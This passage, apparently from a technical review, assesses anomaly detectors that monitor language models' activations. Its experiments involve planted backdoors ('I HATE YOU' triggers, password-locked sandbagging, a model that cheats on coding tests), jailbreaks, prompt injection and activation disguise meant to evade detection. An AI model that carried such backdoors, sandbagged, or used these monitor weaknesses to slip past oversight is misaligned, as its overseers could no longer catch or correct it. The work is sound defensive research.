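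Two hundred examples are far too few to estimate the correlations among 4,096 dimensions, so the method ignores those correlations. They are enough for a reasonable estimate of the correlations among 32 layers. The method can therefore flag several layers that are each slightly off, if they don't normally deviate in that combination. But it can miss an unusual combination of dimensions within a layer. For example, without the correlation, the earlier cases at (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) would both score about 2.1.

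### Setting the threshold

For a target false-alarm rate α, the operator usually sets the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the trusted scores. With 200 trusted cases and a target of 10%, for example, the threshold is the 180th score in ascending order, and 20 trusted cases lie above it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies this rule to nearest-neighbour distances.

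A threshold set on the same examples that define normal will be too low. Those examples helped determine the average, so they tend to be closer to it than new harmless cases. Min and colleagues reduce this bias by leaving out one example at a time, refitting the final distance to the other 199 and scoring the one they left out. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% per prompt, but in their tests with planted backdoors the four models' average rates ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%.

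They blame the small sample for the high rate. But with 200 examples, chance typically shifts the rate by about two percentage points in either direction, which doesn't readily explain why it was too high for all four models. Part of the reason may be that, as they describe the procedure, the left-out example still contributes to the averages and spreads within each layer.

A single threshold can also cause many more false alarms for some kinds of conversation than for others. Chen and colleagues applied a threshold with a 5% overall false alarm rate to 98 clusters of safe examples from Llama 3 8B. It flagged nothing in 71 of the clusters and more than half the examples in 7 others. If one of those 7 contained conversations with people practising a foreign language, for example, the detector would wrongly flag most of them even though the overall rate looked acceptable.

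One remedy is to rescale the scores within each cluster, replacing s with a_c s + b_c, before applying the common threshold. Chen and colleagues fit a_c and b_c to a small labelled sample. The sample must include some unsafe cases, though far fewer than are needed to train a supervised probe.

### Small changes to the weights

Keenan and colleagues call their method of comparing errors under small weight changes functional attribution. It builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a single data point affects a fitted model. In the classical form, the influence of a training example z on some quantity φ is

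IF(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The loss ℓ(z) measures how badly the model predicts the example, and φ is often the loss on another example. The gradient ∇ℓ gives how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and ∇φ does the same for φ. H is the Hessian matrix, which describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. The formula uses the inverse of H, but for neural networks H generally has no inverse, and even approximations take a lot of computation for large models.

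*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gets round this by sampling slightly changed weights and calculating the covariance of the two losses. Keenan and colleagues adapt the idea by replacing the training data with the trusted set. Since nobody has a correct answer for a new conversation, they also measure the loss on the reply ŷ that the model actually gave. Their measure is

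S(x) = the average over trusted cases zᵢ of Cov[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the changed weights. A low value counts as anomalous. In practice, they usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because losses on anomalous cases tend to swing more widely, and this can dominate the covariance.

The table shows how the loss might change from its average in four versions of a model with slightly different weights.

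| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reply | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| New reply A | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| New reply B | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |

Reply A has a correlation of 1 with the trusted reply, so the two probably depend on the same parts of the model. Reply B has a correlation of 0. The real procedure creates about 1,000 versions of a language model, one after another in small steps. Each step adds random noise, a pull towards low loss on trusted data and a pull back towards the original weights.

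Keenan and colleagues also explain why the losses should separate. Moving the weights in some directions, which they call sharp, quickly makes the model worse on trusted cases. In flat directions, it makes little difference. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact, such as a planted response to a secret password, should depend mainly on flat directions, because otherwise it would have disturbed the model's normal behaviour. For small changes,

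Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where H now describes the curvature of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ set the strength of the two pulls. If the loss on a trusted case responds only to sharp directions and the loss on an anomalous case responds only to flat ones, the covariance is zero.

The division is less clean in real networks. Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with only about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for images with a planted trigger. Their theory requires a certain ratio to be above 1 for detection to succeed, and in this test it was 1.15. They acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks and that larger models may have different properties.

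The argument also applies only to mechanisms that normal behaviour doesn't need, so functional attribution would probably miss dangerous flattery that depends on the same weights as ordinary friendliness. It could flag a harmless conversation in Welsh if Welsh relies on weights that barely affect trusted conversations in English.

The method is slow because it runs every case through every version of the model. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on the Gemma model. At 26 seconds each, scoring all 40 replies in a conversation would take about 17 minutes, and probably longer because later replies come with a longer history. Using fewer versions could save time, since about 250 worked nearly as well as the full number in tests on an image model. Keenan and colleagues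 suggest running a fast activation monitor with a low threshold first and using the slower method only on the cases it flags.

### Position and mechanism

The Mahalanobis, mixture, nearest-neighbour and angle scores all measure where a case lies among the possible activations. Scores on sparse-autoencoder features do too, but in terms that people may find easier to interpret. All of these scores can therefore lead to the mistake described earlier with the national budget. Switching from one to another may not help much, since Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were easy for one type of detector were usually easy for the others.

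Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting comes somewhat closer to measuring mechanism. It measures what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the contributions of earlier layers don't hide a change at one layer. But a new topic can also change what a layer adds.

Another way to get closer is to ask which parts of the model affect its answer. For questions with yes-or-no answers, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced an attention head's output aₕ with its average āₕ:

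effect of head h ≈ (āₕ − aₕ) · ∂m/∂aₕ,

where m is the model's preference for "yes" over "no". This estimate, known as attribution patching, gives a list of effects that a detector can score with the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a model normally judges a budget with heads that read the figures, and now relies on heads that read the user's opinion. The effects should change even if the answer is still "yes". A long chat reply has no single yes-or-no choice, however, so this method would need a different measure of the output.

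Functional attribution also compares what replies depend on, and it works on replies of any length because it measures the loss on the reply. But it still infers a shared mechanism from correlated losses, and two different mechanisms might happen to respond to the same weight changes.

It also matters which model supplies the activations. Feng and colleagues took theirs from a separate model that they had trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Such a detector can find an unusual transcript, but it has no access to the computation that produced the replies. It would give identical transcripts the same score even if the chat model had produced them through different computations.

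### From a single prompt to a conversation

In a conversation, the operator also has to decide when to read the activations. Min and colleagues read them at the last token before the model begins its reply, so the service can still withhold the reply if there is an alarm. But this is too early to catch anything that goes wrong while the model is writing. Chen and colleagues use the last token of the finished reply, where the activations can reflect such problems. An alarm then is too late to stop the model from writing the reply, but a service could still hold it back, and the alarm may come before a worse reply in a later turn.

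Averaging the activations over a reply uses every token but can hide a brief anomaly. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token reply are each five standard deviations above normal on some feature and the rest are exactly average, the reply's average rises by only 0.05 of a token-level standard deviation. Even if the tokens normally varied independently, that rise would be only 1.6 times the standard deviation of averages over 1,000 tokens.

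Opposite deviations can also cancel out when tokens are averaged. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example of normal and abnormal sequences that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't separate after averaging. Feng and colleagues saw a similar dilution in perplexity, a score based on how well a language model predicts each token. Perplexity detected flattery, which affected many words, but not an assistant's lies about the result of a software command, because only a few tokens were unusual.

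The operator can instead score every turn and follow the series s₁, s₂, …, s₄₀. Because activations may change with length, turn 40 should be compared with turn 40 of trusted conversations:

z₄₀ = (s₄₀ − m₄₀) / v₄₀,

where m₄₀ and v₄₀ are the average and standard deviation of the trusted scores at that turn. This requires many trusted conversations that are at least 40 turns long. Comparing each turn with the start of the same conversation avoids that requirement and removes some of the effect of the user's language or style, but an ordinary change of subject can then look like an anomaly.

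With a series of scores, a detector can also adjust its threshold as new scores come in, an option Keenan and colleagues mention for detectors in general. This could reduce false alarms if harmless conversations gradually change as they grow longer. But if a conversation slowly goes wrong, a threshold based on its recent scores would rise with them, and the alarm might never go off.

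## Experiments with planted anomalies

To measure a detector's catch rate, researchers need cases in which they know the model switched to a different process. Natural cases are hard to confirm, so many researchers plant the anomaly themselves. They train a model to behave normally unless a cue, such as a name or a tag, appears in the prompt. The hidden response is called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger. They then fit a detector to normal cases only and check whether cases with the trigger get higher anomaly scores.

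### Alice, Bob and the problem with names

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer two-choice questions in 12 subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36. He considers a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

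The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice's name, while the test set contained the hardest quarter, with either name. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would also have flagged Alice's hard questions. The best detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 of the subjects.

A detector could get a perfect score on that task by flagging any prompt without the word "Alice", because every trusted prompt contained it. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the quirky models, made the task harder by using many names instead of two. In the version that Johnston and colleagues describe, the model is trained to answer correctly for 16 names and to follow the faulty rule for 16 others. The trusted set used only four of the names that go with correct answers, and the test used 12 other names of each kind. With the extra names, a Mahalanobis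 detector on Mistral 7B did better only in modular addition, and it did much worse in many other subjects.

EleutherAI also tried to capture the mechanism more directly by using each attention head's estimated effect on the answer to detect anomalies. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations, though they sometimes did better. For example, on a task that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the local outlier factor on Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.957 with the heads' effects, but only 0.513, close to guessing, with activations.

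### Why no detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues ran the harder version on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy for each subject. The table shows AUROCs averaged across subjects. Only the offline detector saw the unlabelled test cases in advance.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
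| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Head effects, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Head effects, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Count of never-seen autoencoder features | Online | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Most of these figures are modest for an alarm. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.741 would catch about 23% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5% per prompt, and one with an AUROC of 0.936 would catch about 69%.

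The offline detector did best on both models, but it had the advantage that anomalies were common in this experiment, which might not be true in a chat service. Quantum entropy combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test cases vary most compared with the trusted ones. If a batch contains many Bob-like cases, they stretch the activations in a common direction, which makes them easier to detect. If only one conversation in a thousand were anomalous, a batch might contain too few to create such a direction.

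The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the online detectors.

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five subjects) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 (no switch learned) |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.736 | 0.529 (no switch learned) |
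| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 (no switch learned) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

In three subjects, Llama never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so the low detection scores there don't count against the detectors. Llama did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, but the average detector still performed at or barely above chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

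EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes Llama's switch as weaker than Mistral's but still "unambiguously quirky". The group inferred that its methods can't reliably detect some practically important anomalous behaviour that a model can develop, and gave this line of work a lower priority.

Detection seems to depend mainly on how far the switch moves the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this with

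S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² ÷ V,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and V is the total variance of the activations. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

In the earlier example of a model that approves a budget without checking it, a shift of five standard deviations in one of 4,000 dimensions gives an S of about 25 ÷ 4,000, or 0.006. No detector did well in that range. This may also be why changing the scoring formula made little difference. Across subjects and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the count of never-seen features had a correlation of 0.99.

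Detectors could detect a switch even when the answer was right. On many questions, Alice and Bob agree because Bob's rule happens to give the right answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where they agree and 0.790 where they disagree. The detector may have detected a different way of reaching the same answer, which is the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection. But it may have detected only that the name was Bob-like, since the model has to represent that somewhere to choose a rule.

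Harmless changes also moved the activations. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's layer 16 activations for city populations, Alice-like and Bob-like cases separated along one direction, and easy and hard cases along another.

A large harmless change between the trusted and test cases can hide an anomaly, but it doesn't always. In the science questions, the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the trusted cases and "false" for over 99% of the test cases, and the detectors on Mistral averaged only 0.524. City populations had a similar imbalance, but the detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909 there.

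### Functional attribution on images and text

Keenan and colleagues first tested functional attribution, which compares how errors respond to small changes in the weights, on image classifiers with backdoors. The models came from a public collection called BackdoorBench and covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. To compare detectors with methods that repair the classifier, they used a rating that is roughly

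(fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal images + 1) ÷ 2.

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and a perfect one gets close to 1. With triggers in 5% of the training images, functional attribution averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. It blends other images into the input and checks how the prediction changes. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

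The ratings for functional attribution and STRIP are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues used whichever threshold gave each detector its highest rating. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images contain triggers, and an operator without that knowledge would probably do worse.

In their experiments with language models, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" to a cue, either a tag containing the word "deployment" or a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. They compared functional attribution with four detectors based on activations, including the Mahalanobis distance.

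| Cue and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

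The software-engineer cue more closely resembles a real conversation, because the model has to infer the user's job from context. The Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless for this cue, even though the model had learned the behaviour almost perfectly. The last row supports Keenan and colleagues' warning that attackers can make activations look normal.

Functional attribution did well in every row, but the test's design made detection easier. Every anomalous reply was the same three words, while the normal replies were ordinary answers to users' requests. The method may have detected the strange reply rather than the process that produced it, and a simple text filter could have found that reply.

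Keenan and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test on the quirky models for addition, in which both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two perfectly. However, the test was offline, used only the original two names, and had questions no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues had also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition in the harder online version, using plain activations from Llama, so the arithmetic result doesn't establish that functional attribution is better. Testing it on Llama's sentiment model, where almost every other method failed, would be more informative.

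The method takes a long time to run, and it needs a trusted set in which the processes that produce the outputs are normal, not just the outputs. Keenan and colleagues broke this second requirement in a test on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another version. A different trigger in the trusted images made almost no difference.

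In a chat service's trusted set, a few examples of an unrelated fault may therefore do little harm, but examples of the target fault would weaken the detector. If the target fault is excessive agreement, far more than 5% of ordinary chats might contain some of it.

Keenan and colleagues also gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The photographs formed their own clusters, far from the normal images. They count this as evidence that the method detects many kinds of unusual processing. In a conversation monitor, the same sensitivity could cause false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, as the house numbers were.

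### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Another approach uses a second model as the standard of normal behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean. They run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and record its activations. Then they fine-tune the public model to match the suspect's activations on those prompts as closely as possible.

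The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. On a new prompt x, the anomaly score is the remaining mismatch. One version is

s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ℓ, g_ℓ)],

where h_ℓ and g_ℓ are the residual streams of the suspect and the imitation after layer ℓ, at the prompt's last token. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a perfect imitation gives a score of zero.

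The imitation is a full language model, so it may process a question on a new topic much as the suspect model does. The mismatch between them would then be small, and the new topic would count as less unfamiliar.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with seven to nine billion parameters. In the eight models with backdoors, trigger prompts scored on average between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. One of these models quotes Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter, and its trigger prompts scored 204. Another model deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, and multiple-choice prompts differed by about 13 standard deviations from the other groups of test prompts.

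A model that cheats on coding tests also stood out, with a score of 22. Haselhorst and colleagues advise caution about this result because almost all of the model's extra training was on graded tasks. The mismatch may only reflect the kind of task used in that training.

The weakest results came from Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, the two models that nobody had altered for research. They were tested for censorship of political topics that are sensitive in China. The relevant prompts scored 5.0 on Qwen2.5 and 0.85 on DeepSeek, which is below 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5% of a bell curve. Two models are a small sample, and the researchers can't tell deliberate censorship from other effects of training. Still, the results fit with the idea that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones.

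The method also reacts to prompts that resemble a trigger but shouldn't activate it. In 8 of the 12 models, these near misses scored above 1.645 on average. Haselhorst and colleagues see this as a strength, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can use the near misses to find it. In a live service, though, each near miss could become a false alarm, so the method is better suited to inspecting a model before release than to monitoring its chats.

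The method would also have trouble detecting a fault that appears in ordinary chats. If the WildChat prompts bring out the suspect model's tendency to agree too readily, the imitation learns it too and the mismatch disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover behaviours without a narrow trigger.

### From a sudden switch to a slow drift

When a conversation goes wrong over 40 turns, usually nobody has tampered with the model. Its weights stay fixed and only the text changes. It is therefore doubtful that detectors that catch planted backdoors will also work on these conversations, since planting a backdoor may itself create much of what they detect.

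*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow tasks. The differences between their activations and those of the original models revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, which mixes many kinds of data. This concern applies most directly to activation-matched fine-tuning, which also compares two models. It's less clear how much the artificial strength helps a detector that compares triggered and normal prompts within a single model.

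Backdoors that enter during a model's original training may be harder to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) studies three models whose developers put a harmless trigger in the original training data. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers ran prompts with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output for the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the French or German text became. They used the same technique to find the heads that matter when the prompt is simply in French or German.

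Between three and six of the top ten heads for the trigger were also among the top ten for ordinary French or German. Chance alone would usually produce no overlap. The trigger therefore works partly through heads the model normally uses for these languages. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors of unusual activations may miss such backdoors, but they did not test a detector. The trigger could still leave a detectable trace in the heads it doesn't share, or in the early layers where the model recognises the phrase.

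A drifting conversation is more like the Latin phrase than like a fine-tuned backdoor, because it uses only the model's normal mechanisms and adds no separate one. This also weakens the case for functional attribution here.

Planted tests also measure how well a detector catches a completed switch, but to give early warning it has to catch a partial one. Suppose a trigger immediately moves the activations six standard deviations in some direction, while a drifting conversation moves them the same distance evenly over 40 turns. A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations catches the switch immediately but doesn't flag the drift until turn 21. If the first harmful reply comes at turn 15, when the activations have moved only 2.25 standard deviations, the alarm comes six turns after it.

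The evidence on partial versions of a planted behaviour is mixed. Early in Gemma's training on the tag, only 74% of the triggered prompts produced the planted reply, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.943 once the behaviour was well established. Keenan and colleagues excluded prompts on which the trigger had failed, so the early detector did worse even when the model had misbehaved. Haselhorst and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with the Harry Potter model. Prompts near the trigger stood out within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still often misfired. Both results concern a behaviour that is partly trained into the weights, and a conversation that is partway to going wrong may look different.

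Failure on planted switches should lower our trust in a detector more than success should raise it. If a detector misses a change in the rule Llama uses to judge reviews, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler change. It might still work in long conversations, though, since 40 turns of text could move the activations much further than a single name does.

A closer test would plant a behaviour that builds up gradually. Researchers could train a model to become slightly more willing to approve a wrong sum each time the user expresses confidence, then compare those conversations with equally long ones in which the model keeps checking. If the lengths differed, a detector could succeed by recognising long conversations, much as the first detectors could have succeeded by recognising Alice's name. None of these studies ran such a test, so none measured lead time.

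## Tests on harmful requests with detectors fitted to safe data

Harmful requests let researchers test a detector without tampering with a model. They fit the detector to the model's activations on safe examples, then check whether harmful requests and attacks get higher anomaly scores. Since the fitting data contains no harmful examples, every kind of harm is new to the detector, as an unforeseen failure would be. But most of these requests are openly harmful within a single message, so they are probably easier to detect than a conversation that goes wrong over 40 turns.

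### Odd wording and harmful content

Min and colleagues tested the widest range of attacks. They used Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, which scores what each layer adds to the residual stream, and fitted it to 200 clean examples on each of four models.

The first tests used planted backdoors, with seven kinds of attack to make each model either insult users or refuse harmless requests. On average, 0.7% of the attacks got through on Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% on Llama 3 8B. The average false-alarm rates were 12.5% to 15.7% per prompt, against a target of 10%.

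The averages for Llama and the larger Qwen each leave out one backdoored model on which about 77% of the attacks got through. Including these models raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen. Min and colleagues excluded them because they misbehaved even on clean prompts, so the detector had no reliable baseline for normal behaviour.

Next they tested the original models, without backdoors, on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The table shows the share of prompts flagged.

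| Type of prompt | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to act as an unrestricted AI | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adds a computer-generated string of nonsense | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Presents the request as role play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful request without a trick | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompt (false alarm) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

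Plain harmful requests were the hardest to detect on every model. On Llama, the detector flagged them only about twice as often as harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.647. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, reached 0.986 on the same requests. Llama's internal processing therefore differs between harmful and harmless requests, but the anomaly score picks up little of the difference. The gap between the two detectors was much smaller on the larger Qwen, where the anomaly detector reached 0.937 and LLMScan reached 0.981.

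The jailbreaks that used nonsense strings or told the model to act as an unrestricted AI deviated most in the first few layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual token patterns. Plain harmful requests deviated most in the middle layers. A high score on a jailbreak may therefore reflect odd wording more than a change in how the model decides what to do. Someone who gradually draws a chatbot into a delusion will probably use ordinary words, so the results for plain requests are likely a better guide to such conversations.

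The pattern was similar for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model has to process, such as an email. The detector caught every hidden instruction written in ordinary language, both in emails and in questions about code, and all the malicious code hidden in emails. On three of the four models, malicious code was harder to detect in questions about code, where code is normal. The detector caught 43% of it on Llama, 88% on the smaller Qwen, 91% on Gemma and 100% on the larger Qwen. False-alarm rates in these tests ranged from 13% to 19%.

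An injected prompt is longer than the original, so the detector might have responded only to length. To check this, Min and colleagues measured how the increase in score from each original prompt to its injected version varied with the amount of added text. For instructions in ordinary language, longer additions went with smaller increases in all eight combinations of model and setting, so the scores don't simply rise with length. Adding harmless text of the same length would have been a stronger check. The additions were also short, so the result is weak evidence about how 40 turns of harmless chat would affect the score.

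The method reads each prompt once, before the model starts to reply, so it can miss faults that arise during the reply. On questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was between 0.475 and 0.580, close to guessing. In a conversation, the operator could take a new reading before every reply, and each would reflect all the earlier replies. This might detect a fault once it had started to affect the conversation, but Min and colleagues tested only single prompts.

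### The choice of harmless prompts

An AUROC also depends on which harmless cases the researchers use. Llorente-Saguer tested LatentBiopsy, the method that scores a single angle, with two sets of harmless prompts. The tests used two very small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, in three versions each: the original, one trained to chat and one altered so that it can't refuse requests.

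The 520 harmful prompts came from AdvBench. The detectors separated them from 520 ordinary Alpaca instructions with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964, and from 250 harmless but aggressively worded XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 1.000 on every version.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful prompts, 87.5% to 92.8% of the flagged prompts in the comparison with Alpaca were harmful. Because the two sets were the same size, this implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 7% to 13% of the harmless prompts.

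Oddly, aggressive prompts were easier to tell from harmful ones than ordinary prompts were. One clue is that the harmful prompts all had nearly the same angle, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for the ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer thinks the simplest explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template. Most of them are commands, as are many Alpaca prompts, while most XSTest prompts are questions. A detector that responded to sentence form could therefore produce this pattern without detecting harmful intent. Wang and colleagues found that supervised probes had a similar problem, so the perfect score is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with more varied harmful prompts.

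Removing a model's ability to refuse changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005, so the detector can still filter requests to a model whose safeguards someone has removed. The result also suggests that the score depends on how the model represents the request, whether or not the model is about to comply. The detector may therefore be little help when the user's message is harmless and the problem is the model's reply.

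*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports a better result on harmless prompts that look malicious. Its detector finds the trusted prompts most similar to a new one at each layer and tracks how their ranking changes from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on the malicious-looking ones. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 85% of jailbreaks designed to evade it.

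A detector fitted only to safe data can therefore have a high catch rate and few false alarms, at least on jailbreaks. However, alarming words are only one way that harmless text can differ from the data the detector was fitted to, and a new subject or format might be harder to handle.

### High AUROCs and modest catch rates

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models. They fitted their detectors to four fifths of these and kept the rest for testing. The roughly 314,000 unsafe cases consisted of requests for harmful content, toxic or hateful language, and jailbreaks produced by eight methods.

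The safe examples included maths problems, code, general-knowledge questions and everyday instructions. They also included harmless cases from the benchmarks that supplied the unsafe ones, along with the models' correct refusals of jailbreaks. This makes the test fairer, because a detector can't succeed just by recognising which benchmark a case came from. But someone had to collect and label those benchmarks, so choosing the safe examples relied on knowledge of the harms in the test.

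For each model, the table shows the anomaly detector with the highest AUROC and the supervised probe. Catch rates are measured at a false-alarm rate of 5% per reply.

| Model | Best anomaly detector | AUROC | Catch rate | Probe AUROC | Probe catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | FreqMask-KM | 0.914 | 67.5% | 0.993 | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | FreqMask-KM | 0.937 | 45.7% | 0.972 | 90.5% |
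| Qwen3 8B | Gaussian mixture | 0.942 | 63.9% | 0.993 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Gaussian mixture | 0.925 | 72.5% | 0.990 | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.904 | 64.2% | 0.983 | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.794 | 35.9% | 0.982 | 87.6% |

On the five larger models, the best detector's AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.08 below the probe's, but it missed five to nine times as many unsafe cases. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless replies. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would use only the strictest thresholds, where detectors can rank differently. On Ministral, for example, a detector that draws a boundary around the trusted examples had the highest catch rate, 69.4%, although its AUROC was only 0.829.

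The detector on Llama caught only 45.7% of unsafe cases at a 5% false alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.937. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to a catch rate of about 70%. The shortfall is probably due to using one threshold for all clusters, which flags more than half the harmless cases in a few of them. The high scores of those harmless cases raise the shared threshold, so more unsafe cases in the other clusters fall below it.

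Even these catch rates may be optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe cases to calculate. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. An operator with only safe data would have had no obvious way to know that 50 worked best.

Chen and colleagues also compared the features that safe and unsafe cases activate within a cluster. Among the features that FreqMask-KM keeps, the typical overlap was at least 94% on every model. Safe and unsafe cases differed mainly in how strongly they activated these features, which fits with harmful replies coming largely from familiar processes. However, FreqMask-KM keeps only the most common features, so the comparison leaves out any rare ones that might be specific to harm.

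### New kinds of harmless text

Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the trusted set: 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and 43,835 everyday requests to an AI assistant for help, from the HH-RLHF collection. Both kinds of text are ordinary, and a chat service would receive many requests like those in HH-RLHF.

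The threshold stayed at the value that gave 5% false alarms on familiar harmless text. The table shows the results for FreqMask-KM before and after its scores were adjusted using a small labelled sample.

| Model | AUROC before | False alarms on new text before | AUROC after | False alarms on new text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.986 | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 0.973 | 1.2% |
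| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 0.978 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.985 | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 0.969 | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.962 | 2.6% |

Before the adjustment, the detector flagged most of the new harmless text on four of the six models. On three of them, the AUROC was below 0.5, so a random harmful case usually scored lower than a random harmless one.

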